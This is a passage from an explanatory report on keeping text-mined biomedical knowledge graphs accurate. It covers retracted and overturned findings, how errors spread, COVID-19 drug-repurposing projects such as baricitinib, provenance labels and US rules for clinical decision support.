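Researchers have also shown that fabricated abstracts can distort a knowledge graph built from the literature. A database depends less on any single paper if its curators ask for evidence from more than one research group, as Reactome's do where they can.

### Findings that later research overturned

Many wrong claims come from honest research that later experiments contradict. Wood and colleagues give the example of STK19. Researchers once considered it a kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other molecules, and linked it to signalling by Ras, a protein involved in many cancers. Later work showed that STK19 has no kinase activity and helps repair DNA, and it is now called WHR1. Scientists first described another protein, TCF25, as a switch for genes, but it now appears to help with quality control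 in the cell's protein-making machinery.

A search for retractions won't find claims like these unless the journals also retracted the original papers. Scores that rise with the number of supporting sentences, such as INDRA's, can be higher for an old claim than for its correction, because the old claim has had more time to collect support. Wood and colleagues warn that language models have a similar weakness, since their training data often contains more of the older papers than the corrections.

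*Expert curation in UniProtKB* (Poux, Magrane and colleagues, 2014) describes how UniProt's curators faced this problem with the protein SIRT5. Early laboratory tests suggested that SIRT5 removes small chemical tags called acetyl groups from other proteins. In late 2011, two research teams showed that it is much better at removing two larger tags, malonyl and succinyl groups. In mice without SIRT5, the level of acetyl tags stayed the same but succinyl tags rose sharply, which settled the question for Poux and colleagues.

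UniProt's curators added the new activities but kept the old claim that SIRT5 removes acetyl groups, with a note that this activity may not exist in living organisms. In the Gene Ontology, they added the qualifier NOT to the entry linking SIRT5 to this activity. They also linked every statement to its source so that users could judge the conflict for themselves. This was useful because other researchers were still publishing papers about the old activity, some based on test-tube experiments. A plain triple would hide the disagreement, and deleting the old claim would leave readers wondering whether the curators had missed those papers.

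### Withdrawing a fact

The first step is to find out whether a paper's status has changed, and some sources are much better for this than others. *Challenges in Identifying the Retracted Status of an Article* (2021) tested how bibliographic databases label 150 retracted articles. PubMed labelled all of them, while Scopus labelled 50% of those it covered and Web of Science 59%. But Mohasel Arjomandi found that PubMed flagged only 88.8% of the retracted papers in Retraction Watch that have a PubMed identifier. Reactome's team checks both PubMed and Retraction Watch, which seems sensible.

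When a check turns up a retraction, the team can work through these steps:

1. Find every fact that cites the paper.
2. Read the notice to see whether it affects the finding.
3. If it does, remove the paper from the evidence for each fact and recalculate any confidence score.
4. Withdraw the facts that have no other support.
5. Trace anything that people or software inferred from the withdrawn facts.

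The third step can change a score considerably. With the error rates used earlier to illustrate INDRA's formula, a fact with three supporting sentences has a 7.6% chance of being an extraction error. If two of the sentences come from retracted papers, the chance rises to 33.5%, and a team with a limit of 10% would need to check the fact again.

Marking a fact as withdrawn is better than deleting it. *The Confidence Information Ontology* proposes a standard vocabulary for how much trust a database entry deserves, including the term "rejected". If a curator deletes an entry after a retraction, someone who finds the original paper may assume that nobody has processed it yet. With the "rejected" label, the entry stays on record but no longer affects summaries.

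The record also helps keep the fact from being added again. A program that processes the same paper again will extract the same fact, and without a record of the earlier decision, a reviewer may accept it. UniProt's Gene Ontology team has used a blacklist of annotations as one of its quality controls, according to *Understanding how and why the Gene Ontology and its annotations evolve* (2014).

Retracted papers are easier to remove from a database that software rebuilds regularly. Grissa and colleagues update their collection of texts every weekend, and the update removes any article that PubMed has marked as retracted. SemMedDB's coverage ended in May 2024, so its users have to check for later retractions themselves.

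SemMedDB probably includes many papers that were retracted after its final version. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the median time from publication to retraction was 22 months. If that holds more widely, then of the papers published in the last 22 months of SemMedDB's coverage that were eventually retracted, more than half would have been retracted after the final version. The true share may be higher, because the median leaves out papers that journals had not yet retracted.

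### How far an error can spread

According to Wood and colleagues' figures, each of the Gene Ontology's 1.2 million curated entries supports more than 800 inferred ones on average. If 1% of the curated entries were wrong and each supported the average number of inferred entries, about 10 million inferred entries would be wrong too. The effect of each error would vary widely, since some genes have far more relatives in other species than others.

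The same links can spread a correction. After UniProt's curators revised the SIRT5 entries, they wrote a rule that applied the new information to more than 3,000 unreviewed entries for related proteins. The rule assigns the two newly discovered activities only to proteins that have the right binding site, because the version of SIRT5 in a malaria parasite lacks that site and removes different chemical groups.

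Without such links, an error can last a long time. Poux and colleagues cite a mistake in Swiss-Prot that persisted for 20 years and spread to other databases. They add that the scientists who discovered it didn't contact UniProt before publishing. A database therefore needs an easy way for users to report errors, and somebody to deal with the reports promptly.

Database teams can do little about the months or years a journal takes to retract a paper, but they can learn of the retraction sooner by checking more often. A team that checks once a year will learn of a retraction six months late on average, while one that checks weekly will learn of it within days. Until the team finds out, users may download facts extracted from the paper and other databases may copy them.

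To trace and reverse an error, a database has to store more than the triple and a link to a paper:

| Information stored | What it allows the team to do |
|---|---|
| Paper identifier, version and evidence passage | Find every fact from a retracted paper or an old preprint |
| Extraction program, its version and the reviewer | Find other facts that may have the same mistake |
| Each supporting and contradicting paper, listed separately | See what evidence remains after a retraction |
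| Type of experiment, and the original study if the source is a review | Explain conflicts and avoid counting one study twice |
| Current status, with the date and reason for each change | Keep a withdrawn fact from returning, or restore it if the withdrawal was a mistake |
| Links to every entry inferred from the fact | Correct those entries as well |
| Date of the last status check | See which papers are due for another check |

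Suppose a database holds the claim that STK19 is a kinase, and software has used it to infer the same activity for 40 related proteins in other species. A curator marks the original claim as rejected and cites the newer research. The software then follows the stored links to the 40 inferred entries. If 37 of them have no other evidence, it can withdraw them automatically. The other three have their own experimental evidence, so a curator has to read the papers that report it before deciding whether to keep those entries.

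Databases that copied the claim earlier will still have it. With each release, the team can publish a list of withdrawn and corrected facts, using permanent identifiers so that other teams' software can find and update the same entries.

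## Literature mining during the COVID-19 pandemic

Researchers published papers on COVID-19 far faster than curators could process them. By July 2021, a PubMed search found more than 170,000 articles about the disease or its virus, or over 300 a day since the start of 2020. Many text-mining teams worked from the COVID-19 Open Research Dataset (CORD-19), a free collection of papers and preprints that also includes older research on coronaviruses. It held almost 480,000 items by October 2021, over ten times as many as at its launch in 2020.

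Some estimates of how fast COVID-19 papers were being published were too high. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 Literature Knowledge Graph Construction and Drug Repurposing Report Generation*, gave a figure of nearly 2,700 new papers a day in spring 2020. PubMed's own list of COVID-19 papers held only about 60,000 articles that October, so they seem to have compared an April count from PubMed with the June size of a broader collection.

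Several projects extracted facts from this literature and used human review at different stages. Curators on the COVID-19 Disease Map reviewed every fact before it entered the map. In their 2020 drug study, Zhang and colleagues relied on a classifier trained on human judgments. At the drug company BenevolentAI, scientists reviewed the drugs that a knowledge graph suggested, but not the facts in the graph.

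### Review before entry: the COVID-19 Disease Map

The Disease Map is a set of diagrams showing what the virus does inside human cells, drawn so that people and simulation software can use them. According to *COVID19 Disease Map, a computational knowledge repository of virus–host interaction mechanisms* (Ostaszewski, Niarakis and colleagues, 2021), over 230 people from 120 institutions contributed. They began in March 2020, and by October 2021 they had 42 diagrams with 1,836 interactions, supported by 617 papers and preprints.

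Text-mining programs, including INDRA, processed CORD-19 and suggested interactions, each linked to its source sentence. Curators could search these or ask a chatbot questions, such as which proteins interact with ACE2, the protein the virus binds to on human cells. Curators then drew the suggestions that looked right into diagrams by hand. Other curators reviewed the diagrams against a checklist, and specialists in the relevant biology corrected the content. Analysts found some mistakes later, when they ran simulations on the diagrams.

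Curators of the Reactome database started before much was known about the new virus. They first curated the well-studied virus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak. Software then inferred the matching steps for the new virus from similarities between the two, and the curators checked the inferred steps against new experiments as they appeared.

The team let software look for missing links between diagrams using some extracted facts that no curator had reviewed. It accepted only facts that had an INDRA score of at least 0.8 and matched an entry in OmniPath, a collection of known interactions, in both the molecules and the direction. This should remove most misreadings, but it also limits the facts to interactions that were already known, even if they were missing from the map.

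The map grew by about 97 interactions a month. Checking all 1,836 interactions at three minutes each would take only 92 hours, so most of the effort must have gone into finding the papers, working out how the steps fit together and drawing them in compatible formats. A team that only wanted a list of correct facts could have worked much faster.

The 617 sources equal about 0.1% of CORD-19, but that comparison is unfair because most COVID-19 papers aren't about molecular mechanisms. A follow-up study, *Drug-target identification in COVID-19 disease mechanisms using computational systems biology approaches* (Niarakis, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2024), gives a better idea of the map's coverage. It looked at which genes became more or less active when the virus infected two types of lung cell. Of the 159 genes that changed in both, only 25 were in the map.

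Some of the other 134 may have changed as a side effect of infection, and curators can't draw a mechanism that nobody has studied. But anyone who relied on the map alone would have missed most of these genes. By then the project had 277 scientists but still only about forty pathways.

Ostaszewski and colleagues don't give an error rate for the finished diagrams. It is reasonable to expect a low one after so much review, but nobody can say how much the extra work improved accuracy.

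### A filter trained on human verdicts

Zhang and colleagues had 2,558,935 SemRep facts left after removing the generic ones, far too many to check one by one. They instead used 6,492 triples that people had marked as correct or incorrect, which would take about 325 hours at three minutes each, and trained six language models to predict the verdict. The best model, PubMedBERT, had a precision of 0.816 and a recall of 0.895 on test triples. It kept 1,907,717 facts. If its test scores carried over to the whole graph, the result was roughly:

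- Kept: 1,557,000 correct facts and 351,000 wrong ones.
- Discarded: 183,000 correct facts and 468,000 wrong ones.

The filter would then have cut the error rate from 32% to 18%. The 32% rate is close to SemRep's measured error rate, which makes the estimate more believable. But the test set had only about 650 triples, and the same model's precision was 0.693 on another set of that size, which the researchers used during training. At that precision, about 586,000 of the facts the filter kept would be wrong.

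At a precision of 0.816, both facts in an explanation that joins two would be correct about two times in three, and at 0.693 they would both be correct less than half the time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining errors were "still significant" and affected their predictions.

They made those predictions with programs that learn the patterns in a graph's existing links and then score possible missing ones, such as "dexamethasone TREATS COVID-19". They trained the programs on papers published up to 11 March 2020, the day the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. They then tested whether the programs gave high ranks to drugs that researchers later tried.

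The answer key was a list of 285 drugs and other treatments taken from 1,167 registered drug trials. A registered trial shows that somebody thought a drug worth testing, so the score measures how well a program anticipated researchers' choices, not which drugs worked. The programs mostly failed to predict malaria drugs such as hydroxychloroquine. This would have lowered their scores, even though Zhang and colleagues note that trial evidence didn't support using those drugs.

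A program called RotatE ranked dexamethasone first. This steroid reduces deaths among patients who need oxygen, so the result is encouraging, but dexamethasone counted no more in the answer key than a drug that had failed. Another program, TransE, had the best overall score.

The choice of program could change almost all of the top suggestions. TransE and a third program, STELP, each ranked about 21,500 candidates, and 47 appeared in the top 1,000 of both, when about 46 would be expected by chance. STELP did badly on the main test, so its list may simply have been poor. But both programs had learned from the same filtered facts, so a user would need more than cleaner facts to decide which list to trust.

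The programs also missed most antiviral drugs. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because many of these drugs work by binding to particular molecules, and SemRep is relatively poor at extracting binding relations.

### Five new candidates and one physician

Zhang and colleagues also searched the graph for drugs that inhibit or interact with something linked to COVID-19. The search returned fifty drugs, ranked by how many such intermediate links each had. Marcelo Fiszman, an author of the study and a physician with a doctorate in medical informatics, examined ten of them. Researchers had already discussed or tested five, including melatonin and losartan. The other five appeared to be new:

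- paclitaxel, a chemotherapy drug
- SB 203580, a compound that blocks an enzyme involved in inflammation
- alpha 2-antiplasmin, a protein found in blood
- pyrrolidine dithiocarbamate, an antioxidant that binds metals
- butylated hydroxytoluene, a food preservative

Fiszman read the literature to check whether each chain of facts made biological sense. One of the eight chains for paclitaxel was that paclitaxel inhibits interleukin-6 and interleukin-6 causes COVID-19. Taken literally, the second fact is false, because a virus causes COVID-19. Interleukin-6 is a signalling protein that contributes to the dangerous inflammation in severe cases, and the study interpreted the link this way. An expert can work out what a badly worded fact like this means, but may also find a plausible explanation for one that is wrong.

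In one example, a chain linked butylated hydroxytoluene to COVID-19 through the claims that it inhibits the protein CD69 and that CD69 predisposes people to COVID-19. A PubMed search for CD69 and COVID-19 found nothing, which should have raised doubts about the second link, although that link may have come from a CORD-19 paper outside PubMed. Zhang and colleagues mention the empty search but still call the link noteworthy.

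The conclusion about alpha 2-antiplasmin is doubtful even if the facts are right. The protein blocks plasmin, an enzyme that may help the virus infect cells. But plasmin also dissolves blood clots, and dangerous clotting is common in severe COVID-19, so blocking plasmin could do harm. The discussion of paclitaxel, a chemotherapy drug, likewise leaves out its serious side effects.

Zhang and colleagues say that they can only propose candidates and that clinical studies would have to test them. One member of the team, a physician, checked the candidates for plausibility. A second expert from outside the project, asked to argue against each drug, might have removed some of the five.

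### COVID-KG left review to its users

Wang and colleagues built another graph, COVID-KG, from 25,534 peer-reviewed papers. It contained 77.8 million links between genes and diseases, or about 3,000 per paper. The graph had 50,864 genes and 7,230 diseases, so more than a fifth of all possible gene-disease pairs were linked. Few of these links can be findings that the papers report, and most probably came from the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database, where the software looked up relations between the names it had found.

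On 186 expert-annotated documents, the software's F-score was 83.6% for names and 78.1% for links. Wang and colleagues describe its components as producing "about 6%-22% false alarms and misses", a range they seem to have calculated by subtracting F-scores from 100%. This calculation can understate the share of extracted facts that are wrong. A system with a precision of 70% and a recall of 88% also has an F-score of about 78%, but 30% of the facts it extracts are wrong.

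The software wrote reports on three drugs that biologists had asked about, answering questions such as what each drug treats and whether it is toxic. Clinicians and medical students on the team checked these reports, along with graphs linking 41 drugs to the disease. They said most of the output was informative and valid, but the paper doesn't give the number of errors they found.

For everything else, Wang and colleagues relied on a written warning. Under the heading "Human review required", they tell users to check the source of every lead before paying for experiments, and not to use the tool directly in treating patients. The advice is sensible, and the graph supplies the sentences users need to check each lead. People had downloaded the graph more than 1,000 times by the time the paper was published, but nobody knows how many of those users checked the leads they found.

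### Baricitinib: review after prediction

Baricitinib is the best-known success of literature mining in the pandemic. Doctors already used it for rheumatoid arthritis when BenevolentAI's scientists identified it as a possible treatment for COVID-19 in January 2020. *Expert-Augmented Computational Drug Repurposing Identified Baricitinib as a Treatment for COVID-19* (Smith, Oechsle and colleagues, 2021) describes the work in unusual detail, though it was written by the company's own staff.

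BenevolentAI's graph combined dozens of databases with facts extracted from papers, and almost 20% of its relations came from the literature alone. It contained little about coronaviruses at first, so the company ran its text-mining software on recent papers and added about 40,000 relations. Nobody checked these relations one by one. Instead, the scientists ran three queries to see whether the results looked reasonable. They were satisfied when the human proteins most often linked to the virus included ACE2 and others already known to matter.

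CDSN, a protein that helps hold skin cells together, was second on that list after ACE2, with 3,873 relations to the virus. This is probably a normalization error, because one of CDSN's aliases is "S", which is also the usual abbreviation for the virus's spike protein. If so, thousands of the new relations were about the wrong protein. The mistake did no obvious harm, since the scientists didn't look for a drug that acts on CDSN.

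The researchers started with a network of 556 proteins linked to the virus. In a small cluster they noticed proteins involved in endocytosis, the process by which cells take in material from outside, and suspected that the virus used it to enter cells. They added more proteins from that process, then others involved in inflammation, which was killing many patients. This led the researchers themselves to ask which approved drugs act on both processes.

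The graph returned 16 drugs. Nine were too weak against the endocytosis enzymes, the most important of which was AAK1. For the other seven, the scientists estimated whether a normal dose would put enough of the drug in a patient's blood. The table covers three of the drugs, using the scientists' reasoning and figures. Concentrations are in nanomoles per litre. The amount needed is the concentration at which a drug occupies half of the AAK1, adjusted for the strength the drug loses inside cells.

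| Drug | Occupies half of AAK1 | Strength lost in cells | Amount needed | Free drug in patients' blood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunitinib | 11 | 1- to 5-fold | 11–55 | 8 |
| Baricitinib | 13 | 2- to 5-fold | 26–66 | 68 |
| Fedratinib | 35 | 30- to 100-fold | 1,000–3,500 | 170 |

Only baricitinib reaches the amount needed. Smith and colleagues admit that the method was "not very accurate", because they had no cell measurements for AAK1 and assumed that each drug lost as much strength in cells against AAK1 as against its main target. Baricitinib also leaves the body through the kidneys, so doctors could probably combine it with antivirals that the liver breaks down.

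The whole search took 48 hours, and the company's recommendation appeared in print in February 2020. According to *Recent progress in discovery of novel AAK1 inhibitors*, other researchers had already reported the crucial fact, that baricitinib binds AAK1 strongly, in 2016, and new laboratory measurements confirmed it after the prediction. The graph's contribution was to connect the 2016 finding to a new disease within days. *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing*, a critical review from September 2026, describes AI's role in much the same way, as speeding up the generation of hypotheses.

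### What the baricitinib trials found

The early reports from hospitals were weak evidence. One described four patients with no comparison group. For another, Smith and colleagues' table lists 25 deaths or cases of ventilation among 20 untreated patients, which must be a misprint, so the 95% fall in mortality that they quote for that study is unreliable too. Randomized trials gave much better evidence:

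| Trial | Patients | Comparison | Result with baricitinib |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTT-2 | 1,033 | Remdesivir with or without baricitinib | 35% fewer deaths, with too few deaths to rule out chance |
| COV-BARRIER | 1,525 | Usual care with or without baricitinib | 8.1% died, against 13.1% |
| RECOVERY | 8,156 | Usual care with or without baricitinib | 12% died, against 14% |

*The 15-Months Clinical Experience of SARS-CoV-2* reports that patients in ACTT-2 who received baricitinib were also 30% more likely to have improved by day 15. Among patients who needed high-flow oxygen or a breathing mask, recovery took 10 days with baricitinib and 18 without it. Serious adverse events occurred in 16% of patients who received the drug and 21% of those who did not.

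In COV-BARRIER, the drug prevented one death for every 20 patients treated and reduced the risk of death by 38%. In RECOVERY, which reported in 2022 and was by far the largest of the three trials, the reduction was only 13%. The drug works, but probably less well than the early trials suggested.

The US Food and Drug Administration authorised baricitinib for emergency use in November 2020, at first only together with remdesivir. It fully approved the drug in May 2022 for hospitalised adults who need oxygen or ventilation.

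These trials don't show that the graph's reasoning was right. Doctors already knew that baricitinib reduces inflammation, and the unusual prediction from the graph was that it would also keep the virus out of cells. A trial that counts deaths can't separate the two effects. The organisers stopped ACTT-4 early because they no longer expected to find a difference between baricitinib and dexamethasone in patients who were all taking remdesivir. Smith and colleagues speculate that remdesivir had made baricitinib's antiviral effect redundant. A simpler explanation is that baricitinib and dexamethasone both help by reducing inflammation.

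### iKraph and its claim of human-level extraction

iKraph is a much larger graph, which a university team and the company Insilicom built from more than 34 million PubMed abstracts. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *A comprehensive large scale biomedical knowledge graph*, a different group from the 2020 study, report about 30.8 million unique relations and say that the extraction is as accurate as human annotation. If that were true, a builder could skip most fact-by-fact review. Two of the researchers own Insilicom.

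The claim is based on a check of 50 random abstracts containing 1,583 pairs of names. That sample is reasonable for estimating an average but small for a graph with so many kinds of relation. The same team won a 2023 competition in which software had to do everything from finding names to choosing relations. The team's F1 score was 0.56 for finding the right pairs and 0.43 when the type of relation also had to be right. The best GPT-4 entry scored 0.34 and 0.17.

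The two results may conflict less than they seem to. The competition's abstracts were unusually dense with relations, and human annotators also disagree with one another. But a user who wants to know whether a drug treats or causes a disease needs the correct type of relation, and the system was far from reliable at identifying it. "Human-level" here means close to human performance on one small sample, which is not enough to justify leaving out reviewers.

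Zhang, Sui and colleagues then tested the graph retrospectively, month by month, from March 2020 to May 2023. A drug counted as a candidate if the graph linked it to COVID-19 through at least one gene. The journal version, *A comprehensive large-scale biomedical knowledge graph for AI-powered data-driven biomedical research*, reports about 1,200 candidates in the first four months. It describes a third of those from the first two months as later "supported" by clinical trials or papers.

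In this test, a drug had support if a paper reported a benefit in patients or if somebody had registered a trial of it, so even hydroxychloroquine would count as supported. Researchers tried a very wide range of drugs during the pandemic, and a list of 1,200 was bound to include many of them. The main paper doesn't report the obvious comparison with 1,200 drugs picked at random.

For cystic fibrosis, the researchers used a stricter test that required a paper to report that the drug helped. On average, 16% of the candidates passed. This figure is probably a better guide to what a user could expect, although some of the candidates that failed may be good ideas that nobody has tried.

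The scoring formula also makes candidates look stronger than they are. It treats every abstract and every gene as independent evidence, and calculates the chance that at least one path from the drug to the disease is right. One candidate, the plant compound genistein, had paths through 25 genes. Even if each path had only a 10% chance of being right, the formula would give 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%. But one correct path doesn't show that the drug works, and unlike INDRA's formula, this one doesn't allow for systematic errors.

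### How much the timing of review mattered

The projects differed enormously in how much their software produced and how much people reviewed:

| Project | Output of the software | What people reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 Disease Map | Suggestions for curators | All 1,836 interactions, before entry |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | 1.9 million filtered facts | 6,492 facts for the filter, then 10 drugs |
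| COVID-KG | 85 million links | Reports on 3 drugs and graphs for 41 |
| BenevolentAI | About 40,000 relations added to a larger graph | 16 drugs |
| iKraph | 30.8 million relations | 50 abstracts, to measure accuracy |

Late review clearly took the least work. BenevolentAI's scientists had to consider 16 drugs instead of 40,000 relations, and they could tolerate much noise because they used the extracted facts mainly to decide where to look. Their final choice depended on laboratory measurements of how strongly each drug binds its targets, which wrong facts about CDSN couldn't change.

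Zhang and colleagues also reviewed only a handful of drugs at the end, but their physician mostly asked whether the extracted chains made sense. BenevolentAI's scientists asked whether a normal dose could work, which gave them a reason to reject most of the list. The choice of question may have mattered more than the timing of the review.

Reviewers who check only the final candidates can't consider a drug that the software never suggested, such as the antivirals missing from Zhang and colleagues' predictions. They also leave the underlying errors in the graph, so the next person to use it has to start the review again. The Disease Map's curators did far more work per fact, but anyone can now reuse those facts for purposes the curators never considered.

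The baricitinib case doesn't show that late review works best. BenevolentAI had experienced drug hunters and a graph built over years, and we know about the case because it succeeded. Smith and colleagues mention another team whose graph suggested 41 approved drugs. Steroids from that list helped patients and hydroxychloroquine generally didn't, but as far as they knew in 2021, nobody had tested the rest in randomized trials. Without a count of the failures, we can learn little from one success about how often the approach works.

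To compare review methods fairly, organisers would give several teams the same papers, software and number of hours for review. Some teams would check facts before entry, some would train a filter and others would review only the final candidates. The organisers would then follow the suggested drugs through randomized trials. Few drugs succeed in trials, so the organisers would have to repeat this for many diseases to tell the methods apart.

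## Safeguards when extracted facts inform research and treatment

The scientists who identified baricitinib could start from unreviewed facts in their knowledge graph because laboratory measurements and clinical trials would test any finding before it reached patients. A doctor who looks up a dose, however, may act on the answer within minutes. How much review a fact needs therefore depends on how people will use it and who could still catch a mistake.

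### Matching review to use

| Use | What a wrong fact costs | Who could still catch it | Review needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the literature | A few minutes on an irrelevant paper | The searcher, on opening the paper | A sample, to measure the error rate |
| Ranking hypotheses | A poor idea near the top of the list, or a good one near the bottom | The scientist who examines the top of the list | The facts behind the leading ideas |
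| Choosing laboratory work | Weeks of work and materials | The laboratory, if the experiment exposes the error | Every fact the experiment depends on, against the full paper |
| Interpreting a patient's genetic test | The wrong treatment or a missed disease, perhaps for relatives too | A laboratory that re-examines the variant, possibly years later | All the evidence, by a panel of specialists |
| Advising on a drug | Harm within hours | A pharmacist or nurse | Every fact, by a specialist, with regular rechecks |

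The last column applies the earlier rule of comparing the expected harm from an error with the effort of a check. It isn't an official standard.

Searchers can tolerate many wrong facts, since they usually open the paper anyway. Missing facts are a bigger problem because searchers never see the papers those facts would have led to. A builder who mainly serves searchers should therefore measure recall as well as precision.

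When software ranks hypotheses, it makes sense to review the extracted facts after the ranking. In the *KG Dashboard* (2025) from Every Cure, a US non-profit that looks for new uses for existing drugs, the median drug has 1,294 links. Checking them at three minutes each would take one person about 65 hours. Reviewers can check the few links behind a leading candidate much faster. But if a false side effect pushes a good drug down the list, they will probably never look at that drug.

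The case for checking extracted facts before laboratory work is very strong. Suppose an experiment costs $10,000 and makes sense only if two extracted facts are both right. At the 69% precision that Ming and colleagues measured on abstracts from 2026, both would be right 48% of the time, so the expected waste is about $5,200. A curator paid $40 an hour could spend a morning checking the two papers and still save money. The experiment may not expose the error, because scientists may conclude that a drug doesn't work when the database listed the wrong protein.

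A doctor who receives a genetic test result rarely sees the papers behind it. A wrong result can lead to unnecessary surgery or leave a dangerous condition unmonitored, so panels such as ClinGen's weigh all the evidence. The testing laboratory should also record which database entry and version it used for each patient, so that it can find the patients whose reports depended on an entry if curators later withdraw it.

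A pharmacist may notice a drug dose that is ten times too high, but one that is 50% too high can look ordinary. A missing warning is even harder to notice. If the software overlooked a dangerous interaction between two drugs, no alert will appear, and the doctor may assume the combination is safe. Before release, the builder should test the database against a list of known dangerous interactions.

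### Separating reviewed and unreviewed facts

A database can hold both reviewed and unreviewed facts if each fact has a status field and every search leaves out unreviewed facts unless the user asks for them. The same default should apply to downloads and automated queries. Downloaded files must also include the status field, because a warning on the website won't help someone whose program downloads the data.

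The label "reviewed" also needs a precise meaning. A crowd worker may have compared the relation with the evidence passage, while a curator may have opened the database entries and read the whole paper. If the record lists the checks each reviewer made, a laboratory can request only facts with confirmed identifiers, and the developers of a search engine can include facts that were checked less thoroughly.

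A conclusion drawn from several facts should have the same review status as the least reviewed of them. For example, if a curator has confirmed that a drug blocks a protein, but only software has linked the protein to a disease, the suggestion that the drug might treat the disease is unreviewed.

### Labelling the kind of knowledge and its origin

Review status doesn't tell users what kind of claim a fact makes. The Biolink Model, a shared vocabulary for biomedical knowledge graphs, has two labels that help with this. *Knowledge level* describes the kind of statement, such as an assertion, an observation or a prediction. *Agent type* records who or what produced it. Typical labels might look like this:

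| How the fact arose | Knowledge level | Agent type |
|---|---|---|
| A curator reads a trial and records that a drug treats a disease | Assertion | Manual agent |
| SemRep extracts the same relation from an abstract | Not provided, if the software can't tell what the authors claimed | Text-mining agent |
| A curator checks SemRep's relation and accepts it | Assertion | Manual validation of automated agent |
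| Software finds fewer heart attacks among patients who take a drug | Statistical association | Data-analysis pipeline |
| A model proposes an untested use for a drug | Prediction | Computational model |

An assertion is a claim that somebody puts forward as true after assessing direct evidence, though it can still be wrong. The Biolink Model's developers generally treat assertions as stronger than entailments, which follow logically from other facts, and entailments as stronger than predictions. Observations and statistical associations don't fit neatly on this scale, according to the model's *Slot* page for knowledge level, because they claim less but stay closer to the data.

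Agent type depends on who or what put the fact into structured form. SemRep's output counts as text-mined even though people wrote the sentences it processes. According to the Biolink Model's *agent type* page, the agent is manual if a curator concludes that a variant causes a disease, even when all the evidence came from computer models and laboratory robots.

Every Cure converts the two labels on each link in its graph, knowledge level and agent type, into numbers. A higher value means a stronger kind of statement for knowledge level and more human involvement for agent type. Every Cure's *Epistemic Robustness* page gives averages of 0.23 for knowledge level and 0.38 for agent type. Their mean is about 0.30, which matches the overall score for the graph.

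SemMedDB scored much lower, averaging −0.45 across the 20.4 million links it supplied in one 2026 release. A low score makes sense for facts that software extracted and nobody reviewed. Every Cure uses SemMedDB anyway, as part of a larger merged graph, RTX-KG2. According to its *First-level Knowledge Sources* page, the organisation chose RTX-KG2 for its strong coverage of drugs, their targets and diseases.

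These scores can help a builder compare sources and decide where to start checking, but they aren't error rates. Two text-mining programs would get the same agent type even if one were right 90% of the time and the other only 50%. A user also can't tell from a source's average whether a particular link is correct.

### How labels get lost when databases merge

Suppose researchers give a drug to mice with a liver disease and report less scarring. Software extracts "drug TREATS liver disease" and stores it as text-mined and unreviewed, with an evidence passage that mentions the mice. A second team merges this database with a curated one and keeps only the triple and the paper's identifier. A third team uses the merged graph in a tool for doctors and wrongly describes its contents as "curated".

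A doctor who uses the tool now sees a treatment with a genuine citation. The screen does not show that the evidence came from mice or that nobody checked the extraction. The triple has not changed, so comparing only the triples would not reveal the problem.

Missing labels can also make one piece of evidence look like two. Every Cure's graph includes RTX-KG2 and ROBOKOP, another merged graph, and both contain facts from Reactome. If the same fact comes from both graphs without a record of its original source, software may count it twice. In the earlier INDRA example, the formula would then give an 11% chance of error when the true figure was still 33.5%.

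Rows from the merged graph on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face vary in how well they record where a fact came from. One row lists Reactome as the original source, ROBOKOP as the graph that passed the fact on, and "manual agent" as the agent type. Another row, about where in the body a gene is active, lists PrimeKG as the original source and the agent type as "not provided". But PrimeKG is itself a merged graph, so a user would have to trace the fact further to find its origin.

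An average score can look good even when many labels are missing. In June 2025, 46.30 million of the 68.38 million links in Every Cure's graph (68%) had neither label, and the graph's average score was 0.29. In a later release, according to Every Cure's *Metrics* page, only 3.38 million of 68.27 million links (5%) had neither, but the average was almost the same, at 0.30.

Losing labels could improve the average score. If a graph of that size lost the labels on 20.4 million links that averaged −0.45, and the software counted those links as zero, the overall average would rise by about 0.13. Builders should therefore publish the share of unlabelled links with any average.

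A builder can merge duplicate triples but keep the evidence for each one separate. Users would then see a single link that lists every supporting record with its original source, paper, passage, labels and review status. The summary might read "1 curated assertion and 12 unreviewed text-mined statements, from 9 papers". The software should count a passage once even if two records cite it, and should treat a record with no labels as unreviewed.

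The team should also count the links under each label before and after the merge, and hold back the release if it can't explain a drop. It should document the labels with the same care. NCATS Translator drops SemMedDB links that have no supporting publication, and its import keeps the fields for both Biolink labels. But the table of relations in its import guide leaves the label columns blank for all 11 relations, so developers have to look for the labels in the data.

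### Showing users the evidence

Citations alone don't make an answer practical to check. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, gave 150 standard prompts to OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. It returned 4,979 citations, or about 33 per answer. A doctor who spent three minutes on each citation would need about 100 minutes to check one answer.

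Clinicians need to see the evidence passage beside each claim, as Bayer's and Roche's curators did. The screen should also show the species or patient group, the paper's current status and the full name for each identifier, which would have exposed the FIP3 mistake at once.

The software should first show the evidence that matters most to the decision. For a dose, that usually means the drug's official label and any warning that applies to the patient. A thirtieth supporting paper adds little and may make the doctor less likely to check any of the papers.

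### US and EU rules

**Databases of genetic variants.** In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance that set up a voluntary scheme for formally recognising databases, *Use of Public Human Genetic Variant Databases to Support Clinical Validity for Genetic and Genomic-Based In Vitro Diagnostics*. A database's operators must use trained, qualified reviewers, disclose conflicts of interest, publish their procedures for evaluating variants and keep track of versions. Companies that develop genetic tests can then cite a recognised database's conclusions as evidence when they apply to the FDA.

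The FDA recognised ClinGen's expert-reviewed variants in December 2018. The FDA's recognition scheme suits expert panel review well, but it covers only conclusions about genetic variants, not text-mined links between drugs and diseases.

**Decision support.** For software that advises clinicians, the main question is whether it counts as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains four conditions in US law. Software is exempt from device regulation if it meets all of them:

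- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns such as heart traces.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or published studies.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

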